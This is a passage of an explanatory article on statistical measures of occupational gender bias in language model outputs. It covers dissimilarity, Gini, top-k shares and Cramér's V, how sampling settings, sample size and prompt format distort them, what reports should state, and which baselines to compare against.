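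The last column separates these cases. The dissimilarity index, which sociologists use to measure segregation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in job shares:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ − mᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of women with job i, and mᵢ is the share of men. In the separate-jobs model, the six differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the women's jobs and the same for the men's. They add up to 2, so D is 1. The index equals the fraction of women who would have to change jobs to match the men's distribution. The formula halves the sum because each move removes a surplus in one job and fills a gap in another.

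The real U.S. workforce is about halfway along this scale. *Revisiting occupational segregation and the valuation of women's work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch, 2025) calculates an index of 46.8 out of 100 for 2024, down from 51.9 in 2010. Among young workers in 2023, the index was much lower for those with a degree (41) than for those without (55), according to Pew Research Center's *Among young U.S. workers without a college degree*.

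Each Gini coefficient in the table covers only the jobs that one sex received. If both sexes share one list of jobs, the padding formula raises the coefficient to 0.67 for the separate-jobs model and 0.50 for the varied one. Separation can therefore raise the Gini coefficient, but listing titles that neither sex received would raise it too, so it is a poor test of separation.

### Different jobs aren't necessarily stereotyped jobs

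The dissimilarity index also does not depend on which jobs are involved. If the women in the separate-jobs model's outputs were engineers, drivers and guards, and the men were nurses, teachers and clerks, D would still be 1.

In Wang and colleagues' sample of 50 men and 50 women from GPT-4o mini, the shares of women and men differ by 50 percentage points for teachers, 44 for environmental scientists, 12 for social workers, 6 for graphic designers and 12 for all other jobs treated as one category. Half of the total is 62 points, so D is 0.62. That is a high value, even though the two largest differences don't follow the usual stereotypes.

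The index also doesn't measure whether one sex gets the worse jobs. A model that made all women maids and all men surgeons would score the same as one that did the reverse. *Segregation of women into low-paying occupations in the United States* extends the standard measures with concentration curves, which show whether one sex is mostly in low-paying work. (These curves do not measure how few jobs a group has.) In the US data, segregation into low-paying work fell further, and for longer, than segregation overall. Someone could apply the same method to a model's outputs by attaching a typical wage to each job.

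To find out whether a difference follows a stereotype, researchers need evidence of what people believe. Chen and colleagues used a 2003 study in which people rated occupations from 1 to 7 by how strongly they associated each one with men. For the same 106 occupations, Chen and colleagues also collected the share of men among real US workers. They ranked the occupations by the share of men among each model's story characters, then compared that ranking with the rankings from the ratings and the worker data. For this they used Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement that Kirk and colleagues used for GPT-2.

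The outputs of all ten models correlated more strongly with the ratings than with the employment data. Tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 for the ratings and from 0.34 to 0.66 for the employment data. This was true even though the models made most of the characters women. In every model, the median occupation had fewer than 20% men, compared with 47% in the employment data.

The two findings are compatible because a ranking doesn't depend on the overall number of women. Suppose a model raises the share of women from 90% to 99% for nurses, from 40% to 70% for lawyers and from 3% to 25% for carpenters. Anyone who only counted women would conclude that the model resists stereotypes, but the order of the jobs from most female to most male hasn't changed.

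The advantage of the ratings over the employment data is fairly small, between 0.03 and 0.12 depending on the model. Some of it may arise because the official data use coarser categories. For example, they combine writers and authors in a single entry, while the ratings treat them separately. The evidence that the models reproduce a stereotyped order is therefore stronger than the evidence that they follow beliefs rather than employment.

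### What a gap in concentration does show

If women and men have different top-k shares, their job distributions also differ, and the dissimilarity index is at least as large as the gap between the shares.

With GPT-2's base prompts, the five most common jobs for women covered 41% of women, and the five most common jobs for men covered 24% of men. The women's top five therefore can't cover more than 24% of men. At least 17% of women would have to change jobs to match the men's distribution, so D is at least 0.17.

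The job titles raise this minimum for D to 0.26. None of the women's top five jobs was in the men's top five, so each can have had at most about 3% of the men, and all five together no more than about 15%. Equal top-k shares, however, are compatible with any value of D, as the same-jobs and separate-jobs models show.

A concentration gap also shows which group has less variety, which the dissimilarity index (D) can't do. Suppose a model makes every woman a nurse and spreads men evenly over ten other jobs. D is 1, as in the varied model, and would still be 1 if the sexes were swapped. The top-1 shares distinguish all three cases, because they are 100% for women and 10% for men in this example and the reverse after the swap.

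Measures of association can completely miss unequal variety if researchers first sort the job titles into broad categories. If all the women are nurses and the men are a mixture of nurses, surgeons, pharmacists and paramedics, everyone falls into the healthcare category, so D across categories is 0.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that most studies of language models look for stereotyped attributes and often overlook "homogeneity bias", the tendency to describe a group too uniformly. It cites work by Lee and colleagues in which models described socially subordinate groups more uniformly than dominant ones, particularly when the groups differed by race.

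Uniformity and stereotyping often occur together. In one of the survey's examples, Cheng asked GPT-4 for stories about people from different groups and found that the stories about Chinese people included references to kung fu. One such story may be harmless, but the problem is easier to see when the same detail recurs across many stories, and a concentration measure would detect that repetition.

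*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, treats stereotyping as one of two ways portrayals of people become too homogeneous. The other is erasure, in which a group hardly appears at all. A narrow set of jobs would be good evidence of stereotyping or erasure if those were the only two causes.

A high concentration alone does not show that a model stereotypes, because the model could give everyone the same few jobs. The lighthouse keepers in Hamilton and Mimno's stories, for example, came from prompts that mentioned no group. A top-5 share for women also cannot detect erasure, because the prompt already specifies a woman. Detecting erasure requires prompts that leave the person's group open.

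Men can be the group with the narrower range of jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made nearly everyone with a male name an engineer, a familiar stereotype. It gave women more varied jobs, but the most common was teacher, so the greater variety doesn't mean it avoided stereotyping them.

### When the prompt fixes the job

Concentration figures for gender within a job are just as easy to misinterpret. Van der Linden and colleagues asked models for a profile of a worker in each of 41 occupations "in the United States", without specifying gender or race. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, from which they collected 1,000.

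| Model | Median top-1 gender share | Median top-1 race share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 1.00 | 0.86 |

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium gave every profile the same gender. The average entropy of gender within an occupation was between 0.15 and 0.45 bits for the four models, compared with 0.66 for real workers. (An even split between women and men would give 1 bit.)

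These outputs resemble the varied model. If each of the 41 occupations had only women or only men, D would be 1. But each sex would be spread evenly over its own occupations, with a Gini coefficient of 0, because the researchers requested the same number of profiles for every occupation. These data therefore can't show how concentrated the jobs are when the model chooses them.

A top-1 gender share close to 1 does not prove that a model exaggerates the existing division of labour. The models usually favoured the gender of most real workers, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%), most of the profiles had the opposite gender. Twenty of these reversals were towards women and seven towards men.

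The clearest case is chefs, 23% of whom are women in the official data, compared with between 59% and 100% in the four models' outputs. In Gemini's outputs, women made up 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers, compared with 15% and 20% in reality. A top-1 share of 100% doesn't show whether the chefs are all men or all women.

van der Linden and colleagues call these reversals counter-stereotypical and suggest that safety training overcorrected the models. That seems plausible for engineers. It's less clear for chefs, because there is also a stereotype that women do the cooking. The real majority in an occupation and the stereotype about it can differ, which is why Chen and colleagues' human ratings are useful.

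Gemini's results for race show the same problem with entropy. Its average race entropy was 1.26 bits, almost equal to the 1.32 bits for real workers, even though a regression estimated that White workers were 44 percentage points below their real share in a typical occupation. Entropy doesn't reflect this gap because it measures how varied the workers are, not which groups are over- or underrepresented.

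Average entropy also hides strong associations in individual jobs. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96.0% of cooks Hispanic, two of the most extreme associations in the data.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested for exaggeration directly by plotting the share of women in each model's profiles against the real share. They separated a general shift, where a group's share rises or falls in most occupations, from the slope, which shows whether already segregated occupations become more segregated. The slopes indicated slight exaggeration of the gender division in three models and almost none in Gemini.

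The general shift is harder to interpret because women gained 7 to 11 percentage points in the separate estimates for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium, but lost 6 points in the estimate that pooled all four models.

### Cramér's V and the Persona Brainstorm Audit

The dissimilarity index compares two groups at a time. For three or more, researchers often use Cramér's V, which measures how strongly group and job are associated. It ranges from 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when the association is as strong as possible.

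The calculation starts from the counts we would expect if gender and job were unrelated. In the GPT-4o mini sample, 29 of the 100 people were teachers, and half of the sample were men. We would therefore expect 14.5 male and 14.5 female teachers, but the model produced 27 and 2. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

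Teachers contribute 12.5² ÷ 14.5 for each sex, or 21.6 in total. All the jobs together give 49.6, again with the less common ones as a single category. Cramér's V then adjusts for the size of the sample and the table:

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of people, k the number of jobs and r the number of groups. With 100 people and two groups, V = √(49.6 ÷ 100) = 0.70. For the three invented models, V is 0, 1 and 1, the same as the dissimilarity index. Like that index, V doesn't depend on which jobs are involved or which group has less variety.

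Cao and colleagues built their method, the Persona Brainstorm Audit, around this measure. They applied it to all 120,000 of their profiles, using three gender categories and the 18 job categories mentioned earlier. They then rescaled V using conventional thresholds for small, medium and large effects, to make tables of different sizes easier to compare. They call rescaled scores from 0.66 to 1 high bias and scores above 1 very high.

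All 12 models had high or very high scores for gender and occupation, from 0.779 (GPT-5 nano) to 1.134 (GPT-5 mini). Scores for gender and social class were much lower, from 0.33 to 0.60. So gender affected people's occupations in these profiles much more than it affected their social class.

A rescaled score of 1 corresponds to a raw V of about 0.35, the conventional threshold for a large effect with three genders, so a score above 1 doesn't mean total separation. If the rescaling is a simple division, even GPT-5 mini's raw V is only about 0.40.

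The table compares the scores with the number of different job titles each model used before sorting.

| Model | Different job titles | Gender–occupation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 519 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4o | 334 | 0.939 |
| GPT-4.1 | 670 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5 | 1,384 | 1.066 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,977 | 1.134 |
| GPT-5 nano | 906 | 0.779 |
| Mistral Medium | 136 | 1.020 |

GPT-5 mini had the most job titles of any model and the strongest association between gender and occupation. Mistral Medium also had a strong association, but with very few titles. The number of titles is only a rough guide to concentration, but these figures are not evidence that more variety means less dependence on gender.

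Cao and colleagues also added up the absolute differences between women's and men's job shares. The total was lowest for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano, at 54 percentage points, and highest for Mistral Medium, at 90. Halving these figures gives dissimilarity indices of 0.27 and 0.45.

Both are below the 0.468 for the US workforce, but this doesn't show that the models separate women and men less than real employers do, because the US figure uses detailed occupations. Combining occupations can only lower the index or leave it unchanged. Pew gives the example of restaurants, where young women without a degree are more likely to be waitresses and young men to be chefs or cooks. A single category for restaurant work would hide that difference. The audit's healthcare category similarly combines doctors and nurses, and women made up 86% to 100% of the nurses in every model.

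Which model is worst also depends on the measure. GPT-5 mini has the highest Cramér's V, while Mistral Medium has the largest gap between women and men on the dissimilarity index. One likely reason is that only V includes non-binary people. The top-k shares showed earlier that this group had the narrowest range of jobs, but a single association score doesn't show that.

To check whether the scores match people's judgement, Cao and colleagues showed nine evaluators charts of the jobs that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano generated, without naming the models. All nine rated GPT-5 mini as more biased, by one point on a four-point scale. This is only a preliminary test, because it used nine people and one pair of models.

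The evaluators' reasons suggest that concentration affects how people judge bias. Five of the nine mentioned how few kinds of work non-binary people had. But the instructions had told evaluators to look for clustering and diversity of roles, so it's unclear how many would have noticed this unprompted.

### Which measures to report together

A concentration measure needs to be paired with one that covers what it leaves out, and the right partner depends on the question.

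| Question | Measures to report together |
|---|---|
| Does the model repeat a few jobs for a group? | Top-1 share and effective number of jobs |
| Do two groups get different jobs, and does one get less variety? | Dissimilarity index and each group's top-5 share |
| Does the same apply to three or more groups? | Cramér's V and each group's top-5 share |
| When the prompt fixes the job, does the model exaggerate the real gender split? | Share of women in the outputs and share of women among real workers |
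| Do the differences follow a stereotype? | Share of women in each job and human ratings of how people see that job |

Each comparison requires consistent job categories, and comparisons between groups also need prompts that differ only in the group. Only the comparison with human ratings tests directly for stereotyping. It's also the hardest to keep up to date, because beliefs about jobs change and vary between countries. Chen and colleagues compared the models with ratings that were already more than twenty years old.

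## How much do settings, prompts and sample size change the figures?

Settings, prompts and sample size can change the figures by more than the gaps between women and men that researchers want to measure. Setting the temperature to zero can raise a top-1 share from 40% to 100%. With only 50 outputs, chance alone can triple a top-5 share. Requesting jobs as a list instead of one at a time can almost eliminate repetition.

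### Temperature and the sampling cutoff

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.4, "teacher" 0.3, "waitress" 0.2 and "clerk" 0.1. At any other temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03.

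| Temperature | Nurse | Teacher | Waitress | Clerk | Effective jobs (Herfindahl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 28% | 23% | 16% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 31% | 17% | 6% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so one job gets every output even if it is only slightly more likely than the others. In *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how models associate places with women or men, temperature had little effect on most models. But as the temperature approached zero, one DeepSeek model often chose the more likely gender even when the two probabilities were nearly identical.

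Job titles longer than one token complicate this, because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 0.40 for "nurse", 0.35 for "security guard" and 0.25 for "security analyst". The first token is then "security" with a probability of 0.60, so at a temperature of 0 the model always writes "security guard" instead of "nurse". Lowering the temperature can therefore change which job is most common as well as how large its share is.

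The sampling cutoff limits the model to its k most likely next tokens. In the four-job example, a cutoff of 2 leaves only nurse, at 57%, and teacher, at 43%. The top-1 share rises, but the Gini coefficient over the jobs that occur falls from 0.25 to 0.07 because the two remaining jobs are almost equally common. A related setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. At 0.9, it would remove only clerk.

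These settings also affect comparisons between groups. For *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generated text about different groups with GPT-2 and a similar model, and used a classifier to find passages that portrayed a group negatively. Raising GPT-2's temperature increased the proportion of such passages from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, which narrowed the gap from 11 percentage points to about 5. In other comparisons, such as the tone of GPT-2's text about Christians and Muslims, changing a setting reversed which group was described more positively.

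The results from Dhamala and colleagues show that a gap at one temperature may not hold at another. They measured how negative the text was, not how concentrated the jobs were, so their results don't show how much a gap in top-5 shares would change.

### Settings that researchers can't control

Researchers who test commercial models often can't choose the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supported only the default of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists the settings each model accepts. Reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is switched off.

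OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature, top-p or the sampling cutoff, and that OpenRouter ignores any values users send for them instead of returning an error. A script written for an older model would still run, so a researcher could publish a temperature that never took effect.

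Some models have other settings that matter as much as temperature. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) used two such models, LLaDA and Dream, to write stories about people in 60 occupations. LLaDA put the probability that a manager was a woman at 66%, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a female main character. The temperature setting of 0.5 can't explain this reversal, because on its own it would have raised the 66% to about 79%.

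Che and colleagues trace the difference to how the software selects which blanks to fill. By default, LLaDA's software proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If it draws a less likely word, it will probably discard it and draw again later. They estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, enough to cut the other option's probability from 40% to 22%. The software also tends to fill in other words before the first pronoun, and those words made a male character more likely.

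For prompts where LLaDA was about equally likely to choose a woman or a man, generating text faster also raised men's share of the main characters, from 55% when the software filled one blank per step to 80% when it filled four. Che and colleagues fixed the occupation and measured gender, so these figures don't measure job concentration. But a rule that discards unlikely words should also favour common job titles over rare ones.

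### When Kirk and colleagues changed GPT-2's settings

Kirk and colleagues used the default temperature of 1 and sampling cutoff of 50 in their main study. In a smaller test, they varied one setting at a time and generated 1,000 sentences per gender for each value. The table covers the cutoff tests, in which the temperature stayed at 1.

| Sampling cutoff | Top-5 share, women | Top-5 share, men | Jobs covering 95%, women | Jobs covering 95%, men | Different jobs, women | Different jobs, men |
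|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 11 | 19 | 30 | 51 |
| 50 (default) | 20.5% | 17.3% | 97 | 82 | 250 | 228 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 82 | 78 | 126 | 123 |
| 500 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 164 | 193 | 204 | 233 |

We would expect the result in the first row, because a cutoff of 1 leaves only the most likely token. A temperature of 0.1 had nearly the same effect, producing one job for men and two for women.

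In the default row, women have the higher top-5 share, as in the main study, but it takes more jobs to cover 95% of their outputs (97 for women, 82 for men). In the main study, it took fewer jobs to cover 90% of women's outputs (43 for women, 66 for men). Both could be true if the two Lorenz curves crossed far down the list. But in Kirk and colleagues' chart of the temperature test, the counts at the default settings are 95 for women and 102 for men, the opposite order from the default row.

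Several entries contradict each other. At a cutoff of 10, 19 jobs cover 95% of the men's outputs, an average of 5% each. The five most common jobs must therefore account for at least 25% of outputs, but the reported share is 5.6%. The same calculation gives at least 43% for women, compared with a reported 4.3%. The top-5 shares and the job counts can't have the same denominator in this row or in the rows for 100 and 500.

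The default row has a different fault, in that its figures imply too many outputs. If 97 of the 250 women's jobs cover 95% of the outputs, the other 153 share at most 5%. Each of those occurred at least once, so there must have been at least 3,060 outputs, far more than 1,000 ten-word sentences could plausibly contain. The row may have come from a larger sample, which would explain why the number of different jobs falls by about half between cutoffs of 50 and 100, when it should rise. A larger sample would also undermine Kirk and colleagues' observation that the default temperature gave the greatest variety of jobs, since they compared the same row with the other temperatures.

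But a larger sample wouldn't explain the difference in top-5 shares. The main study used the same prompts and settings and found 41% for women and 24% for men. With 1,000 outputs, chance would rarely move a share of 41% by more than 3 points, let alone to 20.5%. The test is therefore good evidence that very low settings reduce the outputs to one or two jobs, but it isn't reliable evidence about smaller effects, including whether the gap between women and men depends on the settings. The main result doesn't depend on the test's numbers.

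### Small samples inflate top-k shares

Suppose a model chooses among 50 jobs with equal probability, so the true top-5 share is 10%. If a researcher collects only 50 outputs, each job will occur once on average, but some will occur several times and about 18 won't occur at all.

We can estimate the top-5 share from the binomial distribution. Each job has about an 8% chance of occurring three or more times, so about four of the 50 jobs should. The chance of four or more occurrences is just under 2%, or about one job. A typical top five therefore has counts of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 15 of the 50 outputs. This gives a top-5 share of 30%, three times the true figure.

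The bias arises because the researcher picks the top five after seeing the data, which tends to select jobs that are overrepresented by chance. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. The table gives approximate averages for the same 50 jobs, all of which are included when calculating the Gini coefficient.

| Outputs | Top-5 share (true value 10%) | Gini coefficient (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 0.51 |
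| 500 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 12% | 0.06 |

The bias is smaller when a few jobs really dominate, because chance is then less likely to change which jobs rank highest. Among Wang and colleagues' results, the figure most likely to be too high is Command R+'s top-5 share of 52% for women, which comes from 50 profiles spread over many jobs.

Criminologists have the same problem when they measure how concentrated crime is across streets. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, point out that New York has about 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year. Even if every homicide happened on a different segment, 0.25% of the segments would account for all of them.

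Some researchers leave out streets without crime, but Chalfin and colleagues show that this only partly removes the bias. In the example with 50 jobs and 50 outputs, leaving out the unused jobs lowers the average Gini coefficient from 0.51 to about 0.24, still well above the true value of 0. Chalfin and colleagues instead assign the same number of crimes to streets at random and compare the real concentration with the random one. For jobs, this works if the model chooses from a fixed list. It's harder with an open-ended prompt, because nobody knows how many titles the model could have produced.

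### The Gini coefficient can be biased in either direction

Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, found the opposite bias, with coefficients too low in small populations. His units were people or firms, which correspond to jobs here, so a small population means a short list of jobs. The usual correction, described earlier, is to divide the coefficient by its maximum, which means multiplying it by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of jobs.

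This correction raises the Gini coefficient from 0.39 to 0.52 for the four jobs that GPT-4o mini assigned to the 50 men in Wang and colleagues' sample. It makes almost no difference when there are hundreds of job titles. Deltas found that the correction reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and that the remaining error can make the coefficient too high or too low.

A shortage of outputs pushes the coefficient up instead. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, imagine ten places with one crime each, which have a Gini coefficient of 0. If we delete five of the crimes at random, the coefficient rises to 0.50, although nothing has changed in how crimes come to be where they are. Bernasco and Steenbeek therefore compare the observed distribution with the most even one possible for that number of crimes. With n jobs on the list and c outputs, where c is smaller than n, their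 adjustment amounts to

adjusted G = 1 − (n/c)(1 − G)

With ten places and five crimes, this gives 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 0, as it should. But it has no effect when there are at least as many outputs as jobs, so it would leave the 0.51 in the 50-job example unchanged.

The coefficient behaves differently again if the list contains only the titles that occurred, because a larger sample then brings in more rare titles. Suppose ten common jobs have 9% of the outputs each, and every output in the remaining 10% has a title of its own. The top-5 share is 45% whatever the sample size. If the common jobs appear exactly in proportion, the Gini coefficient for N outputs is

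G = 0.9 − 10 ÷ (10 + 0.1N)

That gives 0.23 for 50 outputs, 0.81 for 1,000 and 0.89 for 7,000, all from the same model with the same prompt.

Sample size may have affected Kirk and colleagues' coefficients for GPT-2 as well as those for XLNet. If each row pools all of its prompts, each gender's coefficient comes from 7,000 sentences in the base case, 14,000 each for sexuality and politics, 28,000 for ethnicity and 35,000 for religion. Part of the rise in the women's coefficient from 0.951 in the base case to 0.956 for religion may therefore come from the larger sample. Sample size can't be the only influence, since the men's coefficient for religion is slightly lower than in the base case. Comparisons between women and men within a row are safer, because both genders had the same number of prompts.

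### Margins of error, the bootstrap and equal samples

If the researcher chooses the job in advance, the 95% margin of error for its share p is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

| Outputs per group | Margin for a share of 40% | Margin for a gap between two such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±19 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 points | ±6.1 points |
| 7,000 | ±1.1 points | ±1.6 points |

With 50 outputs per group, a gap of 15 points between women and men could easily be chance.

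The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but Wang and colleagues' 500 profiles per gender used only 100 names. If a model always gave Jennifer the same job, her five profiles would contain no more information than one. If this were true of every name, the margin for a share of 50% would be about 10 points instead of 4.

There is no equally simple formula for the uncertainty in the Gini coefficient or the effective number of jobs, so researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the outputs, with replacement, and recalculate the measure. After repeating this 1,000 times or more, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When outputs come in groups, they should resample whole groups. Che and colleagues resampled occupations, and for Wang and colleagues' data it would make sense to resample names.

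The bootstrap estimates how much a measure varies, but it doesn't remove the bias of a small sample. Suppose 50 outputs name 50 different jobs, so the top-5 share is 10%. Each bootstrap sample is then 50 draws from 50 equally likely jobs, and the top-5 share of such samples averages about 30%, so nearly all of the bootstrap interval would lie above the observed 10%.

When two groups have different numbers of outputs, the simplest remedy is to cut the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. To compare 35,000 outputs with 7,000, a researcher can draw 7,000 from the larger set without replacement, calculate the measure, and average the results over many draws. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare the number of species at sites where they collected different numbers of specimens. Both figures may still be biased, but the difference in sample size no longer favours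 one group. The groups should be matched on usable outputs rather than prompts, because one group may have more refusals.

### Prompt wording and requests for lists

Small details of a prompt can affect which jobs a model names. Kirk and colleagues' prompts ended in "works as a", which makes "engineer", "accountant" and "electrician" ungrammatical as the next word. GPT-2 probably produced such titles less often than it would have after "works as an". Because they used only one template, their figures may partly reflect its wording.

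*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) compared two published sets of prompts on GPT-2. With ten-token completions, the text about women scored 1.27 times as high for toxicity as the text about men using the first set, and 1.07 times as high using the second. With 50-token completions, the ratio fell slightly to 1.23 for the first set and rose to 1.43 for the second. A researcher using only one set could therefore have concluded that length made little difference or that longer text was more biased, depending on the set.

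*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) found that the answer format also changed the measured gender bias, sometimes enough to reverse rankings. The study put the same questions to three small chat models as multiple choice, a rating scale and an open question. In one question, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. When asked who is bad at maths, Llama 3.1 8B picked the girl from a list of options but wrote "Neither of them" when it could answer freely.

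A menu of occupations would have an even more direct effect on concentration, since it determines how many jobs a model can name.

Asking a model for several jobs at once can hide concentration. Suppose a model answers "nurse" in half of all separate conversations. If a researcher instead asks for 20 different jobs in one reply, "nurse" can fill only one of the 20 places. The top-1 share then can't exceed 5%, and the top-5 share can't exceed 25%, however many replies the researcher collects. Cao and colleagues' request for 20 "diverse" profiles was slightly less strict, but it also pushed the results toward lower concentration.

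Both methods are valid, but their figures aren't comparable. Separate calls show what many users would get if each asked once, while a list shows what one user would get by asking for a whole cast of characters. The jobs in one list aren't independent, so a bootstrap should resample whole replies. Each separate call needs a new conversation, because a model with its earlier answers in context may copy or avoid them.

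### Refusals, missing titles and merged titles

Refusals are most common for the prompts that matter most to bias researchers, so leaving them out can change which groups the results cover. *SPAGBias* asked for ten responses about each place and treated a place as invalid if all ten were refusals. For occupations, a similar rule would remove any group that the model refused to describe every time. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that refusals were typical of free-text answers, so the number of answers lost also depends on the prompt format. It's best to report the refusal rate for each group and to give the top-k shares both with and without refusals in the total.

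When the software fails to find a job title in some outputs, we can calculate how much difference the missing titles could make. If a proportion f of the outputs has no title and the top-5 share among the rest is s, the true share must be between

s(1 − f) and s(1 − f) + f

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing titles belongs to the top five, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. For GPT-2's base prompts, the lower limit for women (37%) is above the upper limit for men (32%), so the top-five share is higher for women even in the worst case. If half of the outputs were missing, the ranges would be roughly 20% to 70% for women and 12% to 62% for men, which overlap too much to show which share is higher.

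Researchers also discard job titles on purpose. For some analyses, Kirk and colleagues removed jobs that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of the sentences, which kept about 81% of the outputs for the base prompts. If this removed the same proportion of outputs for both genders, recalculating their published top-5 shares on the smaller set would raise them from 41% to about 51% for women and from 24% to about 30% for men.

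Different extraction tools can give different results for the same text. Akyürek and colleagues scored GPT-2's completions with two programs that measure how positive a text is. One rated the text about women as slightly more positive than the text about men (a ratio of 1.03), and the other rated it as slightly less positive (0.94). Che and colleagues used a language model to label the gender of each main character and compared its labels with those from a simpler method that counts pronouns. Where the labels differed, human annotators agreed with the language model in 72% of the stories and with the pronoun count in 23%. LLaDA's default rule had a smaller effect when measured with pronoun counts, but in the same direction.

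Merging job titles can change which job is the most common. In the US employment data, combining four kinds of teacher put teaching ahead of nursing. There is no correct level of detail, so a good check is to calculate the results with both narrow and broad categories and see whether the gap between groups appears in both.

### What a report needs to state

Dhamala and colleagues found that many studies of bias used default settings without discussing them and that some reported no settings at all. Akyürek and colleagues recommend a table with a row for each combination of prompts and settings and a column for each measure, so that readers can see whether a result depends on one choice. For diffusion models, Che and colleagues add the rule for filling in blanks.

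For another researcher to reproduce a Gini coefficient or a top-k share, a report should state:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the service used to reach it;
- the full text of every prompt, including any system instructions, and whether each output came from a new conversation or from a list;
- the temperature, sampling cutoff, top-p and maximum length, along with evidence that the service applied them;
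- the number of outputs requested for each group, and how many were refusals, had no job title or were usable;
- the extraction method, the rules for merging titles and any minimum frequency;
- the formula for the Gini coefficient and the list of jobs it covers, including any with a count of zero;
- a margin of error, and whether the bootstrap resampled outputs, names or whole replies.

Reporting only "default settings" isn't enough, because defaults differ between services and can change. Publishing the raw outputs and the count for every job title also helps, since readers can then recalculate every measure with their own categories. Kirk and colleagues put their materials and data online, so someone could still try to find out why the top-5 share for women was 41% in the main study but 20.5% in the smaller test, which used the same prompts and settings.

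## Should a model's job outputs match real employment?

Job outputs should match real employment when they represent real workers, as in a simulated survey. Other uses often call for a different baseline. GPT-2's top-5 share for women is 41%, compared with 17% in the official data. This difference is a fault in a simulated workforce but may be harmless in a story.

Calling a share too high requires a baseline, and choosing one is a question of values. Wang and colleagues separate ideal references, which people choose, from empirical ones, which come from data. Using an empirical reference also involves a value judgment, because someone has to decide that the data are the right standard.

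### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | Top-5 share it implies for women |
|---|---|
| Real employment | 17% in the official data for 2019 |
| Even spread over 500 jobs | 1% |
| Same job distribution for every group | Any value, if men get the same jobs in the same proportions |
| Target chosen for the use | Depends on the use |

The argument for matching outputs to real employment is that anyone can check the employment figures, and that people who take the outputs as information about the world will not be misled.

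An even spread treats every job as equally worth showing. It suits a teacher who wants a poster of jobs that women do, and it doesn't carry over the effects of past discrimination. The Gini coefficient measures how far outputs are from an even spread. The weakness of this target is that it depends on how the list divides jobs. If the list splits "teacher" into four kinds, the target for teachers roughly quadruples. Using 22 broad groups instead of 500 jobs raises the target top-5 share from 1% to 23%.

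Giving every group the same job distribution rests on the idea that a person's group isn't in itself a reason to give them a different job. It requires no employment data and no decision about how common each job should be, so it puts no limit on concentration.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, argue that the target should fit the application. They measured how strongly language models linked jobs with male and female words, and compared the results with a 50–50 split and with US employment data. The Llama and Qwen chat models showed no bias relative to the 50–50 split but notable bias relative to the employment data. A researcher could make a model look good by picking a favorable application, so researchers should choose the application before they measure.

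### Three models from image search

The same question arises with image search results. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations with US employment data. The pictures slightly exaggerated the real gender split. They also slightly underrepresented women overall. In an occupation where half the workers were women, about 45% of the pictures would be expected to show women.

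Kay and colleagues then described three ways in which a search engine could divide the pictures:

- The stereotype model exaggerates the real gender split. People in their tests preferred results that fitted the stereotype, so users might like it, but it could make their beliefs less accurate and narrow their career aspirations.
- The reality model matches employment. It would need only small changes to the existing results and might improve people's estimates over time.
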